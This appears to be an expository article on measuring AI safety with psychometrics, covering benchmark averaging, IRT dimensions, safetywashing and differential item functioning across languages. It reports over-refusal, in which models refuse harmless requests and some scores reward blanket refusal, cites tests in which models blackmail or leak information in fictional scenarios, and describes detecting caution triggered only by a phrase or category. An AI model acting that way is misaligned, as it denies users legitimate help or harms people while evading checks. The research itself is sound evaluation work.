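Many leaderboards average several benchmarks into one safety score. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, but their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are −0.67 and −0.77, so the mean of the three is −0.18. Averaging the scores cancels much of what the three tests have in common. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score means refusing harmless requests, makes the two negative correlations positive and raises the mean to 0.78.

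The reversal also makes the average easier to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated it from 25 items using adaptive testing, which picks each new item based on the model's responses so far. The rank correlation between the short test and the full average was 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after it. For all eight benchmarks, with 25 items picked at random, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82. None of the methods the team tried for choosing better items raised it as much.

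But the reversed average measures strictness, so a model that refused every request would rank first. Although this average is coherent, nobody should use it to rank models by safety. The unreversed average gives some credit for answering harmless requests, but how much depends on how many benchmarks of each kind are in the set.

Suppose a leaderboard averages three benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. A model refuses 70% of the requests on each harmful benchmark and answers 80% of the harmless ones, so its average score is 72.5. Its developer then makes it more cautious about everything, and it now refuses 90% of the harmful requests but answers only 40% of the harmless ones. Its average rises to 77.5, although it refuses harmless requests three times as often as before. With one benchmark of each kind, the same change would have lowered the average from 75 to 65.

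Other data suggest that this trade-off is common. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for generating tests of safety, security and privacy, reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between models' safety scores and their rates of over-refusal. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The trade-off is not inevitable, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in both safety and over-refusal.

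A scoring formula can reward indiscriminate caution even within one benchmark. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, for an F1 of 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that this score beats five of the 21 models they tested, all of which distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

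### Safety and general reasoning

The eight benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues include no ordinary reasoning tests, so their factors can't show how far safety scores depend on general capability. For *BenchMIRT* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) fitted a multidimensional IRT model to the responses of 100 open-weight language models to more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The fitting procedure had no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, but it produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. The same two dimensions appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

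The table shows how some benchmark scores correlate with each dimension. The direction of an estimated dimension is arbitrary. The safety figures here have the opposite sign from those Ai2 publishes, so that a positive number means safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answering academic questions | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | −0.16 | 0.84 |
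| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly refusing jailbreaks | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Answering without relying on stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking or withholding dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 benign ones. Scores on the harmful prompts align with the safety dimension, while scores on the benign ones align more with reasoning. The overall score doesn't show this difference because it includes so few benign prompts. If the score is the share of prompts passed, a model that refused everything would score 89% (2,000 of 2,250). XSTest has about as many benign prompts as harmful ones, and its score aligns partly with each dimension.

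These results differ from those of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who found that answering harmless requests and refusing strictly were opposite ends of one dimension. The choice of benchmarks may partly explain the difference. Answering a harmless request that looks harmful requires both a low tendency to refuse and the ability to identify the request as harmless. A set of benchmarks without reasoning tests has no separate dimension for that ability. The prompts also differ, and OR-Bench-Hard contains the harmless prompts that models refused most often. Ai2 itself stresses that the dimensions depend on the benchmarks included.

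Ai2's model correctly predicted 79% of unseen responses, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's overall benchmark score. The plain average was slightly better, however, at ranking models on randomly chosen unseen questions. Ai2's announcement gives no fit statistics for one or three dimensions, so it is weaker evidence about the number of dimensions than about what the individual benchmarks have in common. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier.

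### The safetywashing debate

The worry that safety benchmarks actually measure capability predates these studies. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. The researchers scored the capability of 26 chat models by each model's position along the single direction in which results on a dozen reasoning and knowledge benchmarks varied most. That direction captured about 71% of the variation. They then correlated the capability scores with the models' ranks on safety benchmarks.

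About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively with capability, between −0.28 and −0.43 depending on the attack. WMDP had a strong negative correlation, from −0.81 to −0.88, as expected for a test that gives lower scores to models that know more about weapons.

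Small differences in a benchmark's design had large effects on its correlation with capability. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so. In the other version, the text contains the answer. Ren and colleagues found correlations with capability of −0.37 for the ambiguous version and 0.77 for the other. They concluded that argument alone can't show whether a safety benchmark measures something distinct from capability, and that new benchmarks should publish their correlation with it.

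Later work supports them on tests of knowledge and comprehension. In Ai2's data, BBQ and WMDP scores still follow reasoning much more closely than they follow safety. The "truthfulness" factor of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues may also largely reflect how much a model knows, since one of its two benchmarks is TruthfulQA. But they scored free-text answers against reference answers, so the 2024 figure for multiple-choice questions may not apply.

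Results for harmful behaviour have changed more. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, and correlated it with resistance to jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.08 across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 across a larger set of 41. They also put models in fictional scenarios where blackmail or leaking information would serve the model's goal. More capable models tended to behave worse in these scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 in the first set and −0.16 in the larger one. Neither change is statistically clear. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents choose dangerous tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality.

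The negative link between capability and jailbreak resistance found in 2024 has not held up as a general rule, and no strong positive link has appeared since. A model's developer seems to matter more than its capability. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between companies accounted for roughly a third of the variation in models' ranks on the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and over half on jailbreaks. Only a handful of companies had enough models for this comparison, but the result fits the idea that refusal depends heavily on deliberate training.

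When a test scores outcomes, a model can still look safe because it is less capable. AgentHarm gives a model tools and a harmful task with several steps, and counts a failed attempt as safe. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models across three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with some of the lowest scores on GPQA, had the best AgentHarm score. On R-Judge, it classified only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

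Those 18 models also show how easily a small sample can suggest a relationship that doesn't exist. Among the first seven models, AgentHarm safety and the recognition of harmless records on R-Judge had a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and telling harmless records from harmful ones. Among all 18, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. AgentHarm's correlation with a separate jailbreak test in ordinary chat was more reliable, at 0.72 after adjustment for capability, as one would expect if both measure willingness to help with harm.

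### Is refusal itself one-dimensional?

Research on languages, however, suggests that some safety benchmarks measure one thing. Zhang and colleagues treated a benchmark as one-dimensional if the first eigenvalue was more than 3 times the second. The ratio was 7.37 on MultiJail, the multilingual set of harmful prompts, and 3.31 on XSafety, a similar benchmark, so they call one-dimensionality well supported for MultiJail and borderline for XSafety.

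Much of the apparent conflict comes from the range of items tested. MultiJail contains prompts meant to be harmful and passes a model only for a safe refusal, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. It has no factual questions and no harmless requests that a model should answer, so it can't reveal a separate dimension of truthfulness or over-refusal. The eight-benchmark study also found close agreement between similar benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

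A sharper test needs a benchmark that contains only harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses one, analyzing the responses of 81 AI models to 398 HarmBench prompts, taken from a public Stanford leaderboard. The prompts include 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. The team compared statistical models that give each AI model a single ability with one that gives it a separate ability for each type of prompt, and judged them by how well they predicted responses left out of the fit.

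The model with separate abilities for direct requests, contextual requests and copyright gave the actual responses a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 77%, compared with about 72% for the best one-dimensional model. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but copyright ability correlated at only 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the language model memorized it, which has little to do with judging whether a request is harmful. Ai2 independently found that HarmBench's copyright prompts align much less with safety than its other prompts do.

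When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, two dimensions still beat one in all five of their tests, but by much less. The typical probability rose from about 74.6% with one dimension to 75.7% with two. So even clearly harmful requests are not strictly one-dimensional, though a single number loses little information for most purposes.

This is compatible with the MultiJail result, because a ratio of eigenvalues tests only whether one dimension dominates. Imagine two equally large groups of items that measure two abilities with correlation r. Leaving aside noise in single responses, the ratio of the first two eigenvalues is

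(1 + r) / (1 − r)

The ratio is about 8.5 at r = 0.79, which is roughly the correlation between direct and contextual requests on HarmBench. This is higher than the ratio on MultiJail. A ratio of 3 requires a correlation of only 0.5, so Zhang and colleagues' rule would pass many benchmarks that measure two distinguishable abilities. XSafety may be one of them.

The MultiJail ratio may also be partly due to the choice of models. The 61 test-takers are 16 base models run at various settings, and 16 of the 61 are versions of Grok. Grok's failure rates reached 28%, while no other family exceeded 12%. If one family fails many prompts that the others pass, those prompts will correlate strongly with one another whatever they are about. Repeating the analysis without Grok would show how much of the dominant dimension remains.

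A single score can be adequate for ranking models but still mislead anyone looking for biased items. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall HarmBench ability and found 13 prompts on which the two companies' models still differed by more than chance. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one such prompt remained. Most of the 13 may therefore reflect different strengths on different types of request. But the closer matching could also have hidden some real differences between the companies, because the sample was small (21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic) and the narrower abilities were estimated from the same prompts being tested.

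## How can a biased item be told apart from a real difference?

When models pass fewer items in one version of a benchmark than in another, either they behave less safely in that version or some of the items have changed. Psychometricians look for changed items by using factor analysis to compare the two versions as wholes and by testing the items one at a time.

### Levels of invariance

Factor analysis describes the response to an item as

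response = intercept + loading × θ + noise

The loading is the strength of the link between the item and the construct, and the intercept is the expected response at θ = 0. Researchers usually check invariance in steps, and each step from configural to scalar adds a requirement:

| Level | What must match between versions | In IRT terms | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Number of factors, and which items load on which | Same dimensions | Structure |
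| Metric | Also the loadings | Same a | Relations with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Same a and same b | Means |
| Partial | Loadings and intercepts of some items only | Same a and same b for those items | Means, if the choice of items is right |

The IRT column comes from rewriting the two-parameter model. The log-odds of passing are a(θ − b), or aθ − ab, so the discrimination a acts as the loading and −ab as the intercept. If two versions of an item have the same a and intercept, they also have the same difficulty b.

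Configural invariance could fail in a language that models barely understand. Passing an item in that language might depend mostly on understanding the prompt, while passing it in English depends on readiness to refuse. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, concludes that groups' scores can't be compared at all without configural invariance.

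Under metric invariance, a one-unit rise in θ means the same in both versions. Suppose an item has a = 1.5 in both, but b = 0 in English and b = 1 in Thai. A model at θ = 1 passes it 82% of the time in English and 50% in Thai. A model at θ = 2 passes it 95% of the time in English and 82% in Thai. In both languages, the extra unit of θ multiplies the odds of passing by about 4.5. Researchers could test whether larger models gain as much readiness to refuse in Thai as in English, but not whether models are less ready to refuse in Thai. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, which uses European Social Survey data, likewise treats covariances and regression coefficients as comparable at this level.

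Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, point out that even this works only if the other variable does not affect individual items directly. For example, if developers of large models had trained them on a few of the English prompts, model size would be linked to those items for reasons unrelated to θ.

Comparing average readiness requires scalar invariance, which *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* describes as equal item difficulties. Real tests seldom meet this standard on every item, so researchers often settle for partial invariance. They let the parameters of some items differ between versions and use the remaining items to put both versions on one scale. To do this, they need to know which items differ.

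### Testing one item at a time

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers of equal ability have different chances of passing it in different groups or versions. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the statistical methods, write the gap between two groups in the log-odds of passing as

δ + γθ

If γ is zero, the gap is the same at every ability level and the DIF is uniform. Otherwise, the gap depends on ability and the DIF is non-uniform. In the two-parameter model, uniform DIF means that only the item's difficulty differs between groups, while non-uniform DIF means that its discrimination differs.

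The Mantel–Haenszel test looks for uniform DIF. It sorts test-takers into strata by their score on the whole test and compares the two versions within each stratum. Suppose 40 models take version 1 of a benchmark and 40 other models take version 2. On one item, the responses are:

| Stratum | Version 1: safe | Version 1: unsafe | Version 2: safe | Version 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low total score | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
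| High total score | 18 | 2 | 14 | 6 |

The odds of a safe response are 3 times as high in version 1 in the low stratum and about 3.9 times as high in the high stratum. To combine the two, the test multiplies the safe responses in version 1 by the unsafe responses in version 2, divides by the number of responses in the stratum, and adds up the strata. It then does the same with the versions swapped and takes the ratio, called the common odds ratio:

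α = (10 × 15/40 + 18 × 6/40) / (5 × 10/40 + 14 × 2/40) = 6.45 / 1.95 = 3.31

Sorting models into strata by score separates differential item functioning (DIF) from a real difference between the groups. For example, models in the low stratum might pass an item 50% of the time and models in the high stratum 90% of the time, whichever version they take. If 30 of the 40 models taking version 1 are in the high stratum, but only 10 of the 40 taking version 2 are, the overall pass rates are 80% and 60%. The common odds ratio is still 1, indicating no DIF, because models with similar scores do equally well on both versions.

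The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, converts the odds ratio to its own scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. Here that gives −2.35 × ln(3.31) = −2.81, and the minus sign means the item favours version 1. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives the usual cut-offs. Ignoring the sign, a value below 1 is negligible and a value of 1.5 or more is large, so −2.81 is a large effect.

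To allow for chance, the full rule counts an item as having large DIF only if the value's magnitude is also significantly greater than 1. With 80 responses, the standard error is about 1.27, so −2.81 is significantly different from 0, but its magnitude is not significantly greater than 1. The item would officially be classed as intermediate. Twice as many responses in the same proportions would move it into the large category. Maeda and Lu say DIF analysis needs hundreds, if not thousands, of test-takers per group for each item. Studies of language models rarely have that many.

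Mantel–Haenszel can miss non-uniform DIF completely. Suppose an item has difficulty b = 0 in both versions, but discrimination a = 1.5 in version 1 and a = 0.5 in version 2. Models with ability θ = 1 pass it 82% of the time in version 1 and 62% in version 2, while models with θ = −1 pass it 18% of the time in version 1 and 38% in version 2. With equal numbers of models at the two levels, the differences cancel and the common odds ratio is 1.

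Logistic regression handles both kinds. It models the log-odds of passing as

β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × version + β₃ × score × version

A nonzero β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. If β₃ is zero, a nonzero β₂ indicates uniform DIF. In the worked example, coding the low stratum and version 1 as 0 and the others as 1 gives β₂ = −1.10 and β₃ = −0.25. β₃ is much smaller in size than its standard error of about 1.1, so there is no sign that the gap depends on the score.

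Lord's chi-square, named after the psychometrician Frederic Lord, compares IRT parameters instead of raw responses. Researchers estimate the item's parameters separately in each version, put both sets on a common scale, and check whether they differ by more than their uncertainty allows. If only difficulty can change, the statistic is

(b₁ − b₂)² / (SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE is the standard error of each estimate. Difficulties of 0 and 1, each with a standard error of 0.3, give 5.6, which is above the usual threshold of 3.84. The full version tests a and b together and can detect both kinds of DIF.

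All these tests depend on how well they match test-takers on θ, the trait being measured. Wallin and Huang note that the total score captures everything the responses reveal about θ only under the one-parameter model. Matching on one score can also create false DIF if the test measures several abilities.

### When the same models take both versions

Language models can take both versions of a test, which makes each model its own stratum. A model that passes the item in both versions, or fails it in both, then adds nothing to either half of the Mantel–Haenszel ratio. The common odds ratio becomes

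α = (models that pass only version 1) / (models that pass only version 2)

Suppose 40 models take both versions of an item, and 17 pass both, 11 pass only version 1, 2 pass only version 2 and 10 fail both. The pass rates are still 28 and 19 out of 40, as in the worked example, but α is now 11/2 = 5.5. McNemar's test compares these two counts, 11 and 2. Lord's chi-square also has to be adjusted, because estimates based on the same models tend to have positively correlated errors. The formula above ignores this correlation, so it usually overstates the uncertainty of the difference.

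Even with pairing, a model's own readiness to refuse may differ between the versions. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for its readiness in each version, and b₁ and b₂ for the item's difficulty. Under the one-parameter model, and if every model's readiness changes by the same amount, the ratio should be

α = e^((θ₁ − θ₂) + (b₂ − b₁))

A ratio of 5.5 corresponds to an exponent of 1.7. The item may be 1.7 units harder in version 2, the models may be 1.7 units less ready to refuse there, or both may have changed by smaller amounts.

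A University of Washington thesis, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026), examines the same problem for changes in prompt wording and layout. It treats each of 6,005 prompt formats as a group and notes that a format, unlike an ordinary group, can change a task's difficulty and the model's capability at once. A shift in one task's own difficulty can be detected only by comparison with the other tasks. In the responses of five open-weight models, scores depended strongly on the format, but only a small set of tasks had such shifts.

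### Why the responses can't settle the question alone

Let m be the extra difficulty of version 2 as a whole, and sⱼ the further shift of item j. Under the one-parameter model, the log-odds of passing item j in version 2 are

θ − bⱼ − m − sⱼ

Adding any constant k to m and subtracting it from every sⱼ leaves every predicted response the same, because the two changes cancel in each item. The data therefore determine only the sum m + sⱼ. More responses make the estimate of that sum more precise, but they don't show how to divide it. A version that is harder by m gives the same predictions as models that are less ready to refuse by m, so the division decides how much of the gap counts as a real difference.

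In an example adapted from Wallin and Huang, five items have shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, and the models are equally ready to refuse in both versions, so m = 0. If someone wrongly assumes that the fifth item hasn't changed, m rises to 0.8 and the shifts of the other four items become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2. These values fit the responses as well as the true ones, but they make the three unbiased items look biased, the most biased item look unbiased, and the models look 0.8 units less ready to refuse in version 2.

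The change does not affect the differences between items. The fourth item's shift is 0.6 larger than the first item's in either account, so the data can show that the two items have moved relative to each other, but not which of them moved.

This is why researchers need anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both versions. Setting an anchor's shift to zero fixes m and all the other shifts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that k is the only ambiguity when discriminations are the same in both groups, the test has at least three items, and the groups are large. One valid anchor is therefore enough in principle. If discriminations can differ, the anchors must also fix the unit of the scale.

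### Choosing anchor items

Researchers can choose anchors by reading the items, for example by keeping prompts that several native speakers judge to be faithful translations. This uses information from outside the responses, but even a faithful translation may be harder in one language than in another. Alternatively, researchers can use the responses themselves to choose the anchors.

Iterative purification starts by using all the other items as anchors for the item under test. It removes the items that show DIF, recalculates the scale from the rest, and repeats until the set stops changing. In the earlier example, the shifts were 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If we ignore sampling noise, compare each item with the average of the other anchors, and flag any difference above 0.5, the first round flags only the fifth item, which differs by 0.65. The fourth differs by just 0.4 because the fifth raised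 the average it was compared with. Once the fifth is removed, the fourth differs by 0.6 and is removed too, leaving the three sound items as anchors.

The same procedure goes wrong if most of the items have changed. Suppose the shifts are 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, perhaps because a translator softened three of the five requests in the same way. In the first round, each sound item differs from the average of the other four by 0.6, and each altered item by only 0.4. Purification therefore discards the sound items and keeps the altered ones as anchors, so their shift of 0.8 is mistaken for a real difference between the versions. The three anchors agree perfectly in the next round, so the output shows no sign of the error.

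Forward selection works in the opposite direction, starting with a short anchor and adding items one by one, beginning with those that looked most stable in a preliminary analysis. Wallin and Huang credit two 2015 papers by Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl with distinguishing the kinds of anchor and the strategies for choosing them. A short anchor is less likely to include a biased item, but it gives a less precise scale than a long anchor whose items are all sound. Forward selection is still circular, because the scale determines which items look stable and those items then determine the next scale.

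Among all the accounts that fit the data equally well, Chen and colleagues choose the one with the smallest total absolute shift, so they don't have to select anchors one by one. When all items have the same discrimination, this places the zero at the median shift, and it is sure to find the right scale if more than half the items are free of DIF. The method also gives valid p-values, unlike ordinary tests run after purification, which treat the anchors as known in advance even though they were selected using the same responses. But it relies on a similar assumption that most items are free of DIF, so it would also fail in the example with three softened requests.

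This assumption suits a mature school test better than a new safety benchmark. Maeda and Lu studied about 42,000 items written for American state exams under fairness guidelines. When they compared girls with boys, only 6% of the items reached a value of 1 on the ETS scale in either direction. A machine-translated set of harmful prompts hasn't had that kind of screening, and the translation software could affect most of the prompts in the same way.

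Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, applied purification to five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, using model families such as Llama and Qwen as the groups. After three rounds, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF between families, while preserving the mix of topics and difficulty. They then used these items to score models from developers whose models had not been used in the selection. The overall rankings barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.90. But among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places on four of the five benchmarks. Random selections of the same number of items typically reversed 11% to 25% of those pairs.

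Close pairs within the same family also swapped places about 10 percentage points more often than under random selection, so differences between families explain only part of the effect. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. The study shows that choosing items by DIF can reverse the order of two close models while leaving the rest of the ranking almost unchanged. It can't show which ranking is correct, and none of its benchmarks tests safety.

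### What to do with a flagged item

Even with the right anchors, a DIF test can show that an item behaves differently across groups but can't explain why. Maeda and Lu trained a language model to predict DIF from the text of exam questions, then looked at which words drove the predictions. Many were from minor topics that the exam was meant to cover. They suggest this is why experts often find nothing wrong with flagged questions. On a safety benchmark, a flagged prompt about drugs might be badly translated, in which case deleting it would correct the score. But models might really be less careful about drugs in that language, and then deleting the prompt would hide a weakness.

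How much a flagged item matters also depends on the other flagged items. In the worked example, low-scoring models passed the item 25 percentage points less often in version 2. On a benchmark of 100 items, that lowers their expected score by a quarter of a point. Ten such items would lower it by 2.5 points if they all favoured version 1, but the effects would cancel if half favoured each version. Wallin and Huang caution that a balanced total doesn't make the individual items acceptable. If the items that became easier were about fraud and those that became harder were about weapons, the overall score would be right even though the scores on both topics were wrong.

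### Is invariance necessary at all?

Like most psychometricians, Sühr and colleagues treat invariance as necessary for comparing groups. Some researchers who compare countries disagree. In *Non-Invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue that invariance tests often fail because survey scales have a lowest and a highest option. When a country's average is close to either end, its answers have little room to vary, so the correlations between questions change even if people understand the questions the same way.

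Pass-or-fail items have the same limit. Two items with pass rates of 50% and 95% can't correlate above 0.23, however closely they measure the same thing. So if models pass nearly every item in English but only half in Swahili, a benchmark could fail an invariance test based on ordinary correlations even if every prompt kept its meaning. Welzel and colleagues add that failing such a test makes little practical difference, because the scores still relate to other variables as theory predicts.

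Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, made three objections:

- Welzel and colleagues treat a value score as a sum that its components define, much as a basket of goods defines a price index. Invariance tests assume instead that an underlying value produces the answers. Meuleman and colleagues say the other side gave too little theoretical reason for its choice.
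- Statistical models for ordered categories already allow for the limits of the answer scale.
- Checking whether scores relate to other variables in the same way in each country assumes that the scores are comparable, which is the point in dispute.

Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that researchers shouldn't apply a single statistical tool too narrowly, but reject the idea that expected correlations should take priority over invariance tests. For example, the readings of a thermometer that is five degrees too high would still correlate with ice cream sales, but comparing its average with another city's would give the wrong temperature difference. Welzel's team answered both replies in *Against the Mainstream*, which offered a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration of the claim that non-invariance is an artefact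 of different averages on a limited scale.

The reply about ordered categories is convincing for pass-or-fail safety items. IRT curves flatten near 0% and 100%, so an IRT model predicts weak correlations there even if the items haven't changed. The argument from arithmetic is stronger against studies that apply ordinary factor analysis to raw scores.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke raise a different objection, which also applies to IRT. They argue that an average can be meaningful even when its parts differ. Medical researchers report a drug's average effect although it helps some patients more than others, and a gap between two groups can likewise be averaged over items with gaps of different sizes. If everyone uses the same fixed test, it doesn't matter that a subset of its items would give a different result. Removing items with DIF may even make the test worse, since the differences can be part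 of what it is meant to measure.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke also criticize the usual remedy, partial invariance. With more than two groups, it can lead researchers to compare Poland with Germany on one set of items and Poland with Austria on another. Every method of choosing the items assumes something about the pattern of DIF that the data can't confirm. Purification and the method of Chen and colleagues work best when a few items have large shifts and the rest have none, but Robitzsch and Lüdtke report that in tests of knowledge and skill the shifts usually spread symmetrically around zero. They see a good case for keeping all the items and treating the variation in their shifts as extra uncertainty. If the shifts vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, they add a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05 to a comparison based on 100 items, and 0.1 to one based on 25.

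Robitzsch and Lüdtke still require the items to be equivalent in translation, and object only to letting a statistical test decide which items to drop. The requirements also depend on the question. A developer who wants to know whether a model refuses fewer of 100 particular prompts in Thai than in English can count the refusals, provided the prompts ask for the same things. Anyone who wants to know whether the model is less ready to refuse harmful requests in Thai in general needs the shifts in individual items to average out to zero. Random differences in wording may average out over a long test, but if a translator softens most of the requests, averaging will not remove the error.

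### Detecting unusual test-takers

DIF tests look for items that behave oddly across many test-takers. Person-fit statistics look for a test-taker whose responses are odd across many items, such as a pupil who fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones. A widely used one, l_z, starts with the log-likelihood of the responses, which measures how probable they are at the test-taker's estimated ability:

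l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

Here x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and P is the predicted chance of passing. The statistic l_z is l minus its expected value at that ability, divided by its standard deviation. A strongly negative l_z means the pattern of passes and fails is much less likely than usual.

For example, a model at θ = 1 might take four items with a = 1.5, two with b = 0 and two with b = 2. Its chance of passing is 82% on each easy item and 18% on each hard one. The person-fit statistic l_z is 0.9 if the model passes the easy items and fails the hard ones, and −4.2 if it does the reverse. Both patterns give the same pass rate and the same estimate of θ, so only l_z distinguishes them.

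Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either on every item, only in the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a certain phrase appeared. They worded the instruction plainly, as a role to play, or with an incentive. A run counted as suspicious if its l_z was −0.87 or lower, which flagged 10% of the 171 models tested without such instructions. Using the 10% cut-off from a standard bell curve, −1.28, would have given the wrong rate of false alarms.

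When the extra caution applied to only part of the test, l_z flagged between 80% and 100% of the runs, depending on the wording and on whether a category or a phrase triggered the caution. When the caution applied throughout, l_z flagged only 35% of the runs (18% for the plain instruction, 20% for the role and 70% for the incentive). The percentages for individual wordings each come from only 10 or 11 runs, so the differences between wordings are uncertain, but the gap between partial and uniform caution is too large to be due to chance.

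The gap arises for a reason similar to the problem with anchors. When a model becomes more cautious about everything, the easy items remain easier for it than the hard ones, so its responses look like those of an ordinary model with a higher θ. In these runs, uniform caution raised the estimated θ by a median of 1.69, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for partial caution. An auditor needs an earlier estimate for the same model to notice such a shift. Comparing a new 40-item test with that estimate flagged 84% of the uniformly cautious runs.

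## Do safety scores mean the same in different languages?

Two studies in 2023 concluded that language models are safest in English, and this became the usual answer. For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built MultiJail from 315 harmful English prompts, which native speakers translated into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to about 1% of the prompts in English. The average was 3.6% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and 10.2% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Researchers call languages with plenty of text on the web high-resource and those with little low-resource. The results seemed to show that models are less safe in lower-resource languages.

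*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern with XSafety, a set of 2,800 prompts in ten languages. All four models tested were safest in English, giving unsafe responses to 8% of the prompts on average, compared with 23% in the other languages. Most of the original prompts were in Chinese. Google Translate produced the other versions, and professional translators corrected them in two rounds.

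Both studies compared raw rates, which can't separate a change in the models' behaviour from a change in the prompts.

### Five terms for one response

Zhang and colleagues collected about 1.9 million responses to MultiJail from 16 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly smaller and cheaper ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language. GPT-5.2 graded the responses from 1 (detailed harmful help) to 5 (a clear refusal), and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as safe.

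Their equation extends the two-parameter model:

P(safe) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

As before, a is the prompt's discrimination. The other terms are:

| Term | What it stands for | Same for all |
|---|---|---|
| θ | A configuration's readiness to refuse in English | Prompts and languages |
| δ | The change in its readiness in another language | Prompts |
| β | A prompt's difficulty in English | Configurations and languages |
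| γ | A language's overall difficulty | Configurations and prompts |
| τ | The extra difficulty of one prompt in one language | Configurations |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero, so a configuration with θ = 1 has an 82% chance of responding safely to a prompt with a = 1.5 and β = 0. Suppose that in Thai, δ = −0.2, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5. Ability then falls to 0.8, difficulty rises to 0.8, and the chance of a safe response drops to 50%. If nothing were peculiar to this prompt in Thai, τ would be zero and the chance would be 68%.

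τ measures DIF, so estimating it requires anchor items. Even with anchors, the responses can't separate γ from a change in δ that all configurations share. Only the priors used in the estimation favour one division over another. The study can therefore show that one model loses more readiness to refuse in Thai than another does. It can't show whether the Thai prompts are harder overall or the models are generally less ready to refuse in Thai.

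The equation predicts responses well. Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the data and compared pairs of one safe and one unsafe response. The equation gave the safe response the higher predicted chance of being safe in 94% of pairs, compared with 89% without τ, so prompts behave differently in different languages. For a language left out of the fit, the figure was 87.5% with or without τ, because nobody can estimate a prompt's gap in a language without responses in it. For a family of models left out of the fit, the equation reached 83%, compared with 86% for a simple table of how often the other families responded safely to each prompt in each language. None of these figures supports the choice of anchors, since the predictions are the same however the difficulty is divided between γ and τ.

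### How reliable are the anchors?

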